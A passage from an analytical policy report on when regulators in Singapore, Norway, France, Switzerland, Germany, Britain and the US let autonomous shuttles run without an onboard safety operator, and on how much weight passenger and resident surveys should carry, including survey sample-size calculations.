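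Siow's reply is even less clear about the public acceptance metric. It does not specify whose acceptance counts, what they are asked or what result the LTA needs. The metric also applies before a vehicle may take passengers. At that stage nobody has ridden the service, so the evidence would have to come from residents, as in the autumn 2025 survey in Punggol, or from riders elsewhere. For the later move to driverless service, the LTA could use a post-ride survey, a survey of residents or both.

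In the Ministry of Transport's *Timeline and Milestones Towards Achieving Islandwide Full Operational Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the then minister, S Iswaran, had already said that deployment depended on safety standards and public acceptance. He expected that meeting the safety standards would "pave the way for public acceptance". Siow's wording goes further, because under it a shuttle could pass every technical test and still fail on acceptance.

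The LTA's own description of the deployment readiness assessment covers the vehicle and its remote operation but does not mention acceptance. Companies may have received more detail privately, but residents who answer a survey can't tell from these documents whether their answers could delay the safety operator's withdrawal.

### Resorts World Sentosa

Singapore had already approved a service without an operator on 17 July 2025, according to the Singapore Land Authority's *Geospatial Power! WeRide* (2025). The service uses WeRide's Robobus to carry visitors around Resorts World Sentosa, an island resort. TTG Asia's *Resorts World Sentosa welcomes autonomous shuttle service to the island* describes a 1.2 km route with four stops that takes about 12 minutes. The average speed is therefore about 6 km/h, slightly faster than walking.

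The approval followed a year of tests of the bus's driving and remote operation, according to Mothership's *Driverless bus without any safety officer approved by LTA* (2025). WeRide said the bus had completed thousands of trips and carried tens of thousands of passengers without an incident. If 5,000 of those trips were full loops, they would total only 6,000 km, and the upper bound on the injury rate would be 500 per million km, so distance alone could not have justified the decision.

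The repetition is more informative. By the rule of three, 5,000 passes through a particular crossing without a failure would put the chance of failure there below about one in 1,700 per pass. Together with the low speed and the tests of remote operation, this makes a more reasonable case for withdrawing the operator on this loop.

The Robobus has no steering wheel or pedals, so its operator probably had less control than one sitting at the wheel in Punggol, and withdrawing that operator may have removed less of a safeguard. The bus also ran only at selected hours and supplemented an existing shuttle service, so visitors who did not want to ride it had an alternative.

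In Carz's *Singapore's driverless bus cleared to run without safety officer* (2025), the LTA's chief technology officer, Lam Wee Shann, said that "constant remote monitoring" could replace the operator once a vehicle had passed the assessments. Constant monitoring may help the supervisor notice errors that the vehicle misses, but limits how many vehicles one person can supervise. If each bus needed its own supervisor, withdrawing the onboard operator would move the job to a control room without saving any staff.

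Mothership's account includes no takeover rate or passenger survey, and the trial totals come from WeRide. The Robobus case shows that the LTA will withdraw an operator, but it gives little indication of what results the LTA would consider good enough in Punggol.

### Later plans in Singapore

In February 2025, Singapore planned to put six 16-seat automated buses on two public bus routes in 2026. The buses would carry an operator at first and move to remote supervision after six months of testing, according to The Star's *Autonomous buses will soon be taking to the streets of Singapore* (2025). The Land Transport Authority (LTA) dropped the plan in October 2026, before the buses entered service, although all six had arrived by March. AsiaOne's *LTA drops plan to trial driverless buses on 2 SBS Transit routes* (2026) reports that the LTA was instead looking at simpler services for particular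 groups, such as employee shuttles.

Announcing a withdrawal date before the service starts can put pressure on everyone to meet it. Six months may be enough on a quiet loop but far too short on a busy bus route. The LTA could avoid this pressure by announcing the evidence it needs and leaving the date open.

The next automated shuttle on Sentosa will start with an operator on board. DANAMIC's *Free Driverless Rides to Sentosa's Siloso and Palawan Beaches* (2026) describes free rides along two beach walks, which a different company, TADA, plans to offer between 1 pm and 7 pm, starting in early 2027. The Robobus approval, also on Sentosa, does not cover these rides.

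### Stavanger

Norway's law on testing self-driving vehicles, in force since 2018, requires trials to proceed gradually as the technology matures, with particular regard for road safety and privacy. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration decides on applications. The Stavanger trial followed this approach, with an operator on board for three years at a typical speed of about 40 km/h.

Teknisk Ukeblad reported that service without the operator was due to start later in July 2026. The attendant on board would be a representative of the authorities. Control-centre staff would watch live camera images over a 5G network, help when the bus sent a request, and approve lane changes and overtaking.

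These permissions make remote supervisors part of ordinary driving. A bus that made three trips an hour and needed permission twice on each would send six requests an hour even if nothing went wrong, nearly as many as the 6.4 operator interventions an hour that researchers recorded in Hamburg's HafenCity. Requiring permission gives the control centre a chance to stop a risky manoeuvre, but a slow reply can leave the bus waiting behind a parked van.

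The bus's laser sensors and thermal cameras had reportedly worked well in Stavanger's frequent fog and rain. That is useful evidence about the operating domain, but Teknisk Ukeblad gives no takeover rate, total distance or passenger survey. If the bus had first run without an operator on the old route, the authority could have compared the results with three years of records.

Stavanger may well be the first European city to allow an eight-metre bus to run in ordinary traffic without a safety driver, which is a considerable step. Teknisk Ukeblad calls it the first time in Europe that a self-driving bus had gone onto the roads without a safety driver, but that is too broad. France had approved an unstaffed shuttle in 2021, the shuttles at the Terhills resort in Belgium had run without operators since April 2023, and the Rivium ParkShuttle had long carried passengers without staff on its own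 track.

### France's test of equivalent safety

The French shuttle was an EasyMile vehicle for up to 12 people at the Oncopole, a cancer hospital and research campus in Toulouse. It ran about 600 metres between a car park and the main building, on a route shared with other traffic. Remote supervision replaced the onboard operator. France approved the removal of the operator on this very short route, but did so before its permanent rules took effect in September 2022.

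Under those rules, an automated road transport system must keep passengers, staff and other road users at least as safe as existing services or comparable systems do. French regulators already used this approach for trams and other guided transport. The company prepares safety files on the design and the particular route, and approved independent assessors review them. The organiser of the service then decides whether to open it.

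How strict the test is depends heavily on what the shuttle is compared with. The injury rates given earlier for American buses and for Singapore's general traffic differ more than sevenfold, although they come from different countries and count injuries differently. A French company could face a similar choice between comparing its shuttle with a minibus fleet and comparing it with all the traffic on a road.

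Comparing a new shuttle with one that assessors have already accepted would save work and let evidence build up from one service to the next. It would also carry any mistake in the first approval into later ones. Assessors can reduce that risk by checking how the earlier shuttle has performed since it began running without an onboard operator, instead of relying on its approval file.

### Zurich Airport and the Swiss rules

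Switzerland has allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes since March 2025. The cantons approve the routes, the Federal Roads Office approves the vehicles, and a person in a control centre has to monitor the driving. Approving each route lets officials consider a particular junction or school entrance, which they can't do when approving a vehicle for the whole country.

Zurich Airport introduced its service in stages in September 2026. The bus ran empty first, and airport employees were expected to start riding about four weeks later. Empty runs show how the vehicle and the control centre perform without an operator on board. They put no passengers at risk, although people outside the bus still face some risk.

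Four weeks is too short to establish an injury rate. A bus that averaged 10 km/h for eight hours a day would cover 2,240 km in 28 days, and even if no one were injured, the upper bound would be about 1,300 injuries per million km. But four weeks could include hundreds of stops, door openings and calls to the control centre, enough to show whether the equipment works and how long the centre takes to respond when a bus is stranded.

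Employees are also easier to prepare than the public. The airport can teach them how to call for help and ask all of them about their rides, including those who decide not to ride again. But as with Nuro's employee trips, the airport would learn little about members of the public, such as travellers with heavy luggage or small children.

### Germany's technical supervisor

German law has allowed Level 4 vehicles to run without a driver in approved areas since 2021. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the responsible state authority approves the area where it will run. The operator is replaced by a technical supervisor, who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, but does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

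The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor gives it and make a safe stop instead if the manoeuvre would endanger someone. This guards against approvals based on an outdated view of the scene.

Since December 2025, Germany has also allowed remote driving under a separate, temporary ordinance. A company that steers a stuck shuttle from a control centre must therefore follow different rules from one whose supervisor only approves a manoeuvre.

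### Britain's pilot permits

Britain distinguishes between trials, which have a safety driver ready to take control, and pilots, which do not. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a vehicle does not qualify for a pilot if someone has to monitor it so that they can intervene immediately for safety. Remote staff may only give the vehicle advice. A bus that depended on constant remote monitoring to catch its errors would probably not qualify, although Singapore replaces the onboard operator with such monitoring.

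A passenger service needs an order exempting it from rules such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended, an official listing of the vehicle as self-driving, and a passenger service permit. The vehicle must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. To judge this, the Vehicle Certification Agency audits the company's processes, reviews the safety case and runs its own confirmatory tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

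The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency assesses the service company, first by reviewing its documents and then by visiting the site. The company has to show how it detects problems with passengers as well as with the vehicle. It must test its remote assistance, including delays and gaps in network coverage. Its incident plan should explain how firefighters can enter and secure the vehicle, how to free trapped passengers and how everyone will reach their destination. These checks cover several of the onboard operator's cabin tasks that a driving test would not cover.

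The department also expects notice of reportable events, such as collisions, within 24 hours and a fuller report within 30 days. It can revoke the exemption if the company breaks the conditions. Certain hardware and software changes require advance notice, with the details decided case by case.

The department considers vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls unlikely to get approval under the current rules. That would exclude many purpose-built shuttles, including designs like the Robobus. A converted minibus could qualify more easily, and its controls would make it easier to put an operator back after an incident.

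*Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance on these permits, explains that a bus-like service also needs the franchising body's consent if it runs in an area with bus franchising. In March 2026 this applied only in London and Greater Manchester. If the body does not answer within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats this as consent. Elsewhere, the national agency only has to consult the affected traffic authorities and emergency services about a bus-like service.

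The law sets no criteria for consent, and the local body does not have to assess the driving. It could therefore refuse because residents are uneasy, and cite a survey as evidence. But nobody has to carry out a survey, and six weeks leaves little time to design one, find a representative sample and analyse the answers. A body that wants survey evidence would have to start work on it during the informal discussions before the company applies.

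Before granting a permit, the national authority must consider whether the service would improve understanding of how to design automated transport for older and disabled people. Permit holders then have to report on how they meet these passengers' needs and keep passengers safe. Finding out how well the service suits older and disabled people is part of a pilot's purpose, so the pilot can start before anyone knows. A passenger survey would fit well into the permit holder's reports, although by then the safety operator has already been withdrawn.

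### Jacksonville and Atlanta

American federal rules regulate the vehicle and leave most questions about who must be on board to the states. Georgia allows a fully automated vehicle to run without a human driver if it can obey traffic law, can stop safely when its system fails, and meets registration and insurance requirements. Florida also does not require a licensed human operator for a fully automated vehicle. Neither state requires a shuttle to pass a public route assessment like Singapore's before the operator leaves.

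Even so, both services described here started with someone on board who could take over. The Atlanta shuttles are part of ATL Spoke, a year-long pilot that began in June 2026. They run every 12 to 15 minutes from noon to 10 pm, and the operator stays in contact with a command centre. WSB-TV reports that the service may expand into other areas if the shuttles "do well", but does not define the phrase. Since state law would allow a qualifying vehicle to run without a driver, the decision to withdraw the operator rests in practice with the service company, Beep, and the public body that runs the pilot, Atlanta Beltline.

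In Jacksonville, Florida, the transport authority opened its NAVI service on 30 June 2025, using vans with an attendant on board. The attendant could take control and therefore counts as an operator in this report. Metro Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026) reports that in its first year the service carried more than 15,200 passengers and covered 61,000 miles (about 98,000 km) in automated mode, with no safety incident caused by the automated driving system.

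The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 31 incidents of that kind per million km with the operator on board. The phrase "caused by" makes the record hard to compare with others. The record would leave out a collision like the one in Gothenburg if investigators blamed the tram, and it might leave out a collision that happened because an operator took over. Federal crash reports offer a partial check, because companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving regardless of fault.

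Jacksonville also shows that a permanent service can still be staffed. Metro Magazine describes NAVI as the country's first permanent automated public transport service, a status that depends on running regularly for the public.

### Where surveys formally count

The table compares the formal requirements. An authority can always take surveys into account informally.

| Place and service | Main evidence | Who checks or decides | What replaces the operator | Formal role of surveys |
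|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: Resorts World Sentosa; Punggol still has operators | Closed-circuit test, remote operations assessment and data from the actual route | LTA, with CETRAN | Constant remote monitoring | Possible evidence for the public acceptance metrics; the LTA has not published the questions or thresholds |
| Norway: Stavanger | Gradual testing on the road | Norwegian Public Roads Administration | Attendant and control centre | None |
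| France: Toulouse, approved before the current rules | Safety at least equal to comparable systems | Independent assessors, then the organiser of the service | Remote supervision | None |
| Switzerland: Zurich Airport | Approval of the vehicle and, on public roads, the route | Federal Roads Office and canton | Control centre | None |
| Germany | Approval of the vehicle and its operating area | Federal and state authorities | Technical supervisor | None |
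| Britain | Safety case, confirmatory tests and checks on the company | Two national agencies, with local consent for some services | Remote staff who may only advise | None required; a local body may cite a survey when it refuses consent |
| Florida and Georgia: Jacksonville and Atlanta | Conditions in state law | Mostly the company and the public body running the service | Nothing yet, because operators remain on board | None |

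## How much weight passenger surveys should carry

An authority deciding whether to withdraw the operator could use a passenger survey in four ways. It could treat high ratings as evidence that the shuttle is safe. It could require a certain level of passenger confidence before withdrawal, as Singapore does in some form. It could use the answers to design the service, or monitor them after withdrawal for early signs of trouble. A survey can be useful for the last three purposes even if it is almost worthless as evidence of safety.

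### Ratings as evidence of safety

Passengers are good witnesses in that they are on every ride, and no authority could afford to put an inspector on each one. They notice things the vehicle may not record, such as a belt that jams, a standing passenger who stumbles or a cyclist who has to swerve.

Passengers' ratings are much less informative, because dangerous failures are so rare that hardly any passenger will have experienced one. Suppose one shuttle causes one injury per million km and another causes 20. If each shuttle carries 900 passengers, one at a time, round a 10 km loop, it covers 9,000 km. The first shuttle has a 99% chance of covering that distance without an injury, and the second has an 84% chance. Both would probably get excellent ratings. If all 900 rides on a shuttle end without an injury, the odds that it is the safer one rise by a factor of only about 1.2, and the company's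 own records would show the lack of injuries without a survey.

A change that makes a shuttle more dangerous can also raise its passenger ratings. An engineer who made the vehicle less inclined to brake for uncertain objects could have this effect, because passengers feel a jolt when the shuttle brakes for a drifting plastic bag but notice nothing when it fails to detect a child who stays on the kerb. In his Straits Times piece, Samuel Chng argues that a smooth, uneventful journey often builds more confidence than pages of technical documentation. He is probably right, but nearly every journey on a moderately dangerous shuttle is also smooth and uneventful.

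Trained operators can also misjudge what they feel from inside the vehicle. The LTA concluded that, in January's collision with a road divider, the operator interrupted a manoeuvre that would probably have ended safely. Passengers, who are untrained and may not be watching the road, are unlikely to judge better.

Reports of particular events are better evidence than ratings because engineers can check them against the vehicle's log. Suppose the log shows 40 hard stops in a month and passengers report 20, of which 15 are in the log. The log contains 75% of the stops passengers reported, and if it also contains about 75% of all hard stops, there were about 53. The true number may be higher, since passengers and sensors are probably both more likely to miss milder stops. A survey could collect these reports with one open question, such as "Did anything worry you during the ride?", if it also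 recorded the time of the trip.

### The near miss of 5 November 2026

In July 2026, 99% of the Punggol riders surveyed felt safe. CNA reported that by November two near misses, one involving a schoolgirl, had worried residents, especially parents of young children.

On the morning of 5 November, a Grab vehicle was testing a new route when it reached a junction at Punggol Field Walk, where a girl and a woman were at the crossing to its left. According to the LTA's preliminary findings, which Chen reports, the vehicle had detected both pedestrians and was tracking them. They had been standing still for some time. The vehicle's light turned green and it began to turn left. The pedestrians also had a green light, and the girl stepped off the kerb.

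The vehicle started to brake and steered right, away from her. The operator then took control, continued braking and steered further away. The girl stopped as the vehicle passed in front of her, and the woman pulled her back. Nobody was hurt. A video of the incident appeared on Facebook that night and soon had more than 260,000 views.

The LTA told Grab to stop testing at such junctions until the investigation was complete, and said it would review whether vehicles should respond differently in these situations. It also reminded pedestrians to wait until traffic had stopped completely. AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way to woman* (2026) stressed the vehicle's conduct and contrasted the incident with riders' positive feedback in July.

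It is uncertain whether this was one of the two incidents in which the LTA found the automated vehicles not at fault, or one of the five for which, according to Xinhua, the LTA is working with the companies on corrective measures. The operator may also not have prevented a collision. The takeover looks necessary on the video, but the vehicle had already begun to brake and steer away, so investigators would need a simulation to estimate whether it would have missed her by itself.

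None of this contradicts the July ratings, because they described other rides. The vehicle was on a test run, so there may have been no passengers to ask. Anyone on board might have felt only some braking and a swerve. A post-ride survey would not have reached the girl or the woman, who were in the most danger.

### Confidence as a condition

The practical reason for making passenger confidence a condition of withdrawing the operator is that a shuttle is of no use to people who refuse to board it, however well it drives. The moral reason is that the public bears much of the risk of withdrawal while the company and the authority save on staff, and engineers cannot work out from data alone how much risk is worth accepting for a better service.

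One example, from the November junction, is how long a shuttle should wait for a child who has a green light but is standing still. Waiting longer delays the passengers and the drivers behind, while going sooner leaves less room to stop if the child moves. A simulation can estimate the delay and the danger, but people have to decide how to balance them, and parents who live nearby have a fair claim to be asked.

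Requiring favourable passenger surveys before withdrawing the operator could allow withdrawal from a popular but unsafe service, or block it on a safe but unfamiliar one. Chng notes that lifts once had attendants because passengers did not trust the machines. A survey requirement might have kept the attendants in place long after the lifts could run safely without them. Shuttles may face the same problem, since people have been warier of imagined unstaffed rides than of real ones.

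An authority can prevent the first error by not letting high passenger confidence make up for weaker safety. Suppose it instead scored both out of 100, gave safety 70% of the weight and required a total of 80. A shuttle with 72 for safety and 99 for confidence would pass with 80.1, while one with 90 for safety and 55 for confidence would fail with 79.5. The less safe shuttle would lose its operator first. Singapore's framework appears to avoid this, because the Ministry of Transport says both technical and public acceptance metrics "must be met".

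The second error is harder to avoid, because separate conditions allow frightened residents to keep the operator on a safe shuttle indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to let low confidence delay withdrawal but not block it permanently. During the delay, the authority would have to find out what people are afraid of, try a remedy and survey them again. If confidence remained low, the authority could still withdraw the operator, but it would have to publish its reasons.

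Any pass mark also gives the company a reason to improve the score rather than the service. It could survey people on sunny mornings or assign its friendliest operators to survey days. Someone independent of the company should therefore choose the days and the respondents.

### People who never board

Riders accept some risk when they board, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers share the road with the shuttle without having made that choice. Post-ride surveys leave out any of them who have never ridden it.

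The great majority of Punggol residents had not ridden the shuttles by July. If about 30% of the 11,500 people who had tried them were residents, as in the LTA's survey, roughly 3,500 residents had taken a ride, which is less than 2% of the district's population of about 200,000.

Asia News Network's *Tough questions lie ahead as Singapore accelerates push for driverless vehicles* reports that the transport ministry said in 2025 that the Punggol shuttles would carry no passengers until "residents and road users" were more comfortable with them. For replacing the onboard operator with a remote one, however, the article mentions only that the technology must be safe enough. Because the onboard operator also helps protect pedestrians, it would be odd to consult them before the first passengers board but not before the operator is withdrawn.

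Their concerns are not new. The Star's *Singaporeans worried over autonomous vehicle tests* (2019) reports that many residents in the west of the island worried about the vehicles' speed and how well they would react to road conditions. Local members of Parliament supported the tests but wanted the companies to do more to explain the safety features. Non-riders can also show their opposition in ways that surveys don't record. Chng contrasts the interest in Punggol's free rides with San Francisco, where vandals attacked a Waymo robotaxi in 2024 and it caught fire.

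One fair objection to surveying non-riders is that nobody surveys pedestrians before giving a human driver a licence. Some non-riders may oppose the shuttles because of jobs or parking, and non-riders are no better than passengers at judging how often a rare failure occurs. These are good reasons not to give them a veto, but they do know the local streets. A parent may know that children from one block run for the bus at 7:15, or that shuttles often creep forward at one crossing, and the company can then add that situation to its tests.

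Questions for non-riders should be specific. Asking "Are you comfortable with automated vehicles?" will draw general opinions about technology. Engineers are more likely to get answers they can use if the survey asks whether someone would step out in front of a slowing shuttle, or let a ten-year-old cross its route alone. Interviewers could ask these questions at crossings and school gates as well as online.

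### When safety evidence and confidence disagree

In the table, safety evidence is adequate only if it would justify withdrawal on that route without any help from a survey.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate safety evidence** | Withdraw the operator in steps and keep surveying | Find out what people fear, deal with it and survey again; consider starting with an attendant or shorter hours |
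| **Inadequate safety evidence** | Keep the operator and publish what evidence is missing | Keep the operator, restrict or suspend the service if there are signs of danger, and correct faults before promoting it |

In Punggol in July 2026, confidence was high, at least among riders, but there was too little evidence to justify withdrawing the operator. This is probably the easiest combination to misjudge. The company wants to use fewer staff, the authority wants to report progress, and a score of 99% makes further testing look excessive. People can present the score as a reason to go ahead without being dishonest. The authority can reduce the temptation by having its safety assessors reach a conclusion before they see the survey results.

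When the safety evidence is adequate but confidence is low, the right response depends on the reason. Passengers who fear other passengers may need an attendant, at least in the evening, but that person need not watch the road. Passengers who doubt the driving may change their minds after riding with the operator seated away from the controls. If pedestrians describe particular close calls, the authority should re-examine the safety evidence, which may not be adequate after all.

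When safety evidence is inadequate and passenger confidence is low, a publicity campaign could do harm. If it worked, it would move the service into the bottom-left box by raising confidence without making anyone safer. If a shuttle hit someone soon afterwards, the people who had been persuaded it was safe would also be hard to persuade again.

### Using the answers to design the service

Surveys are most useful for questions that passengers can answer from experience, such as whether the stop was too far away, the announcement was audible or the wait was tolerable. When the first Punggol route opened to selected residents in January, the companies planned to use the riders' feedback to fine-tune the service before opening it more widely, according to MustShareNews' *First autonomous shuttle route opens for community rides in Punggol*.

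The July survey led to a larger change. Most respondents preferred to choose their own stops, and around 40% wanted more direct routes. The LTA responded with a pilot in which riders book a trip between any two existing stops on two of Grab's routes, and the vehicle takes the most direct route. The LTA plans to add more stops based on residents' feedback.

A design preference can still alter the safety case. The vehicle in November's near miss was testing a new route for this service. The survey did not cause the near miss, and the preference for new routes was sensible, but the authority should test any requested route with an operator on board, however popular the request.

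Design surveys also favour people who already use the service. A wheelchair user who could not get up the ramp will not be among the riders asking for more direct routes. If the company acts only on riders' answers, it may keep improving the service for people it already suits.

### Watching for trouble after withdrawal

After the operator is withdrawn, changes in passenger ratings are more useful than their level. If politeness adds five points to the score both before and after withdrawal, both scores are too high, but the difference between them is correct. A fall in ratings can also point to problems that crash records omit, such as an intercom nobody answers or a group of passengers who frighten others at night.

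Singapore could publish such a series in the LTA's quarterly Pulse Report. The LTA intends the report to help it follow "rider experience and safety trends over time", according to Wong (2026), in *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*. But three months is a long time to leave a fault such as a broken intercom unnoticed, so the company should review the answers at least monthly and read any report of harassment or injury on the day it arrives.

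A company that tests for a fall in the survey score every month at the usual 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. A single poor month should therefore start an inquiry rather than automatically put operators back on board. Missing a real fall is more worrying, and it can happen because uneasy passengers may stop riding and so stop answering the survey. A fall in repeat trips can give an earlier warning than a fall in the score. Chng likewise thinks the real test of trust is whether people keep riding once the novelty and the free fares have gone.

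### A survey for each step of withdrawal

A survey meant to inform withdrawal has to start while the operator is still in the driving seat, because nobody can collect the baseline afterwards. The authority should publish the questions and the pass mark before the first answers come in, then ask the same questions at each of the four steps from an operator at the wheel to no operator on board.

Passengers should also be surveyed the same way at every step. If the operator hands out the form at the first step and passengers get a link by text message at the last, they will give fewer answers out of politeness once the operator is gone, and the score may fall even though they feel no less safe. Texting a link at every step would avoid this.

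The number of riders needed at each step depends on the size of the fall that the authority wants to detect. If p₁ is the share who feel safe before a change and p₂ the share afterwards, the number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means a one in twenty chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or a four in five chance of detecting a real fall of the chosen size. For a fall from 95% to 90%,

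n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

Four steps would therefore take about 1,720 riders. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% would take about 2,200 riders at each step, which may be more than a small service can survey.

The formula applies only when answers are independent, but passengers on the same shuttle experience the same braking. If four people answer from each trip and their answers are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), the required sample rises by 30%, to about 560. Surveying the same people before and after the change can reduce it. If 7% of them stop feeling safe after the change and 2% start to, the net fall is again five points, and about 280 people answering twice would be enough. The researchers would have to follow up with people who stop riding, since their answers matter most.

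"No significant fall" would be a poor pass mark, because the easiest way to meet it is to survey very few people. Suppose 95% feel safe both before and after. With 100 riders in each group, the 95% interval for the change is six points either way, so a serious fall is still possible. With 430 in each group, it is about three points either way. The authority should instead require the interval to exclude a fall of more than, say, five points. A company that surveyed too few people would then fail and have to survey more.

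Disabled riders' results should be reported separately, but most shuttles will carry too few disabled riders for this kind of test. With 50 surveyed at each step, the survey could reliably detect only a fall at least as large as one from 95% to about 76%. The authority should not wait for a fall that large. It can interview nearly all disabled riders, along with disabled residents who tried to board and couldn't, and treat even one account of a passenger stranded in a wheelchair as a fault to correct, whatever the average score.

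Non-riders need a separate survey of randomly sampled households along the route. In the 2025 survey of about 900 Punggol residents, three-quarters were comfortable with riding in automated vehicles. That share could serve as a baseline, and a second survey of the same size could reliably detect a fall to about 69%.

The authority should repeat both surveys after any serious incident, once within a fortnight and again about three months later, because the first round will measure the initial shock and the second how much of it remains. If those still worried are mostly parents who live near one crossing, the engineers should examine that crossing first.
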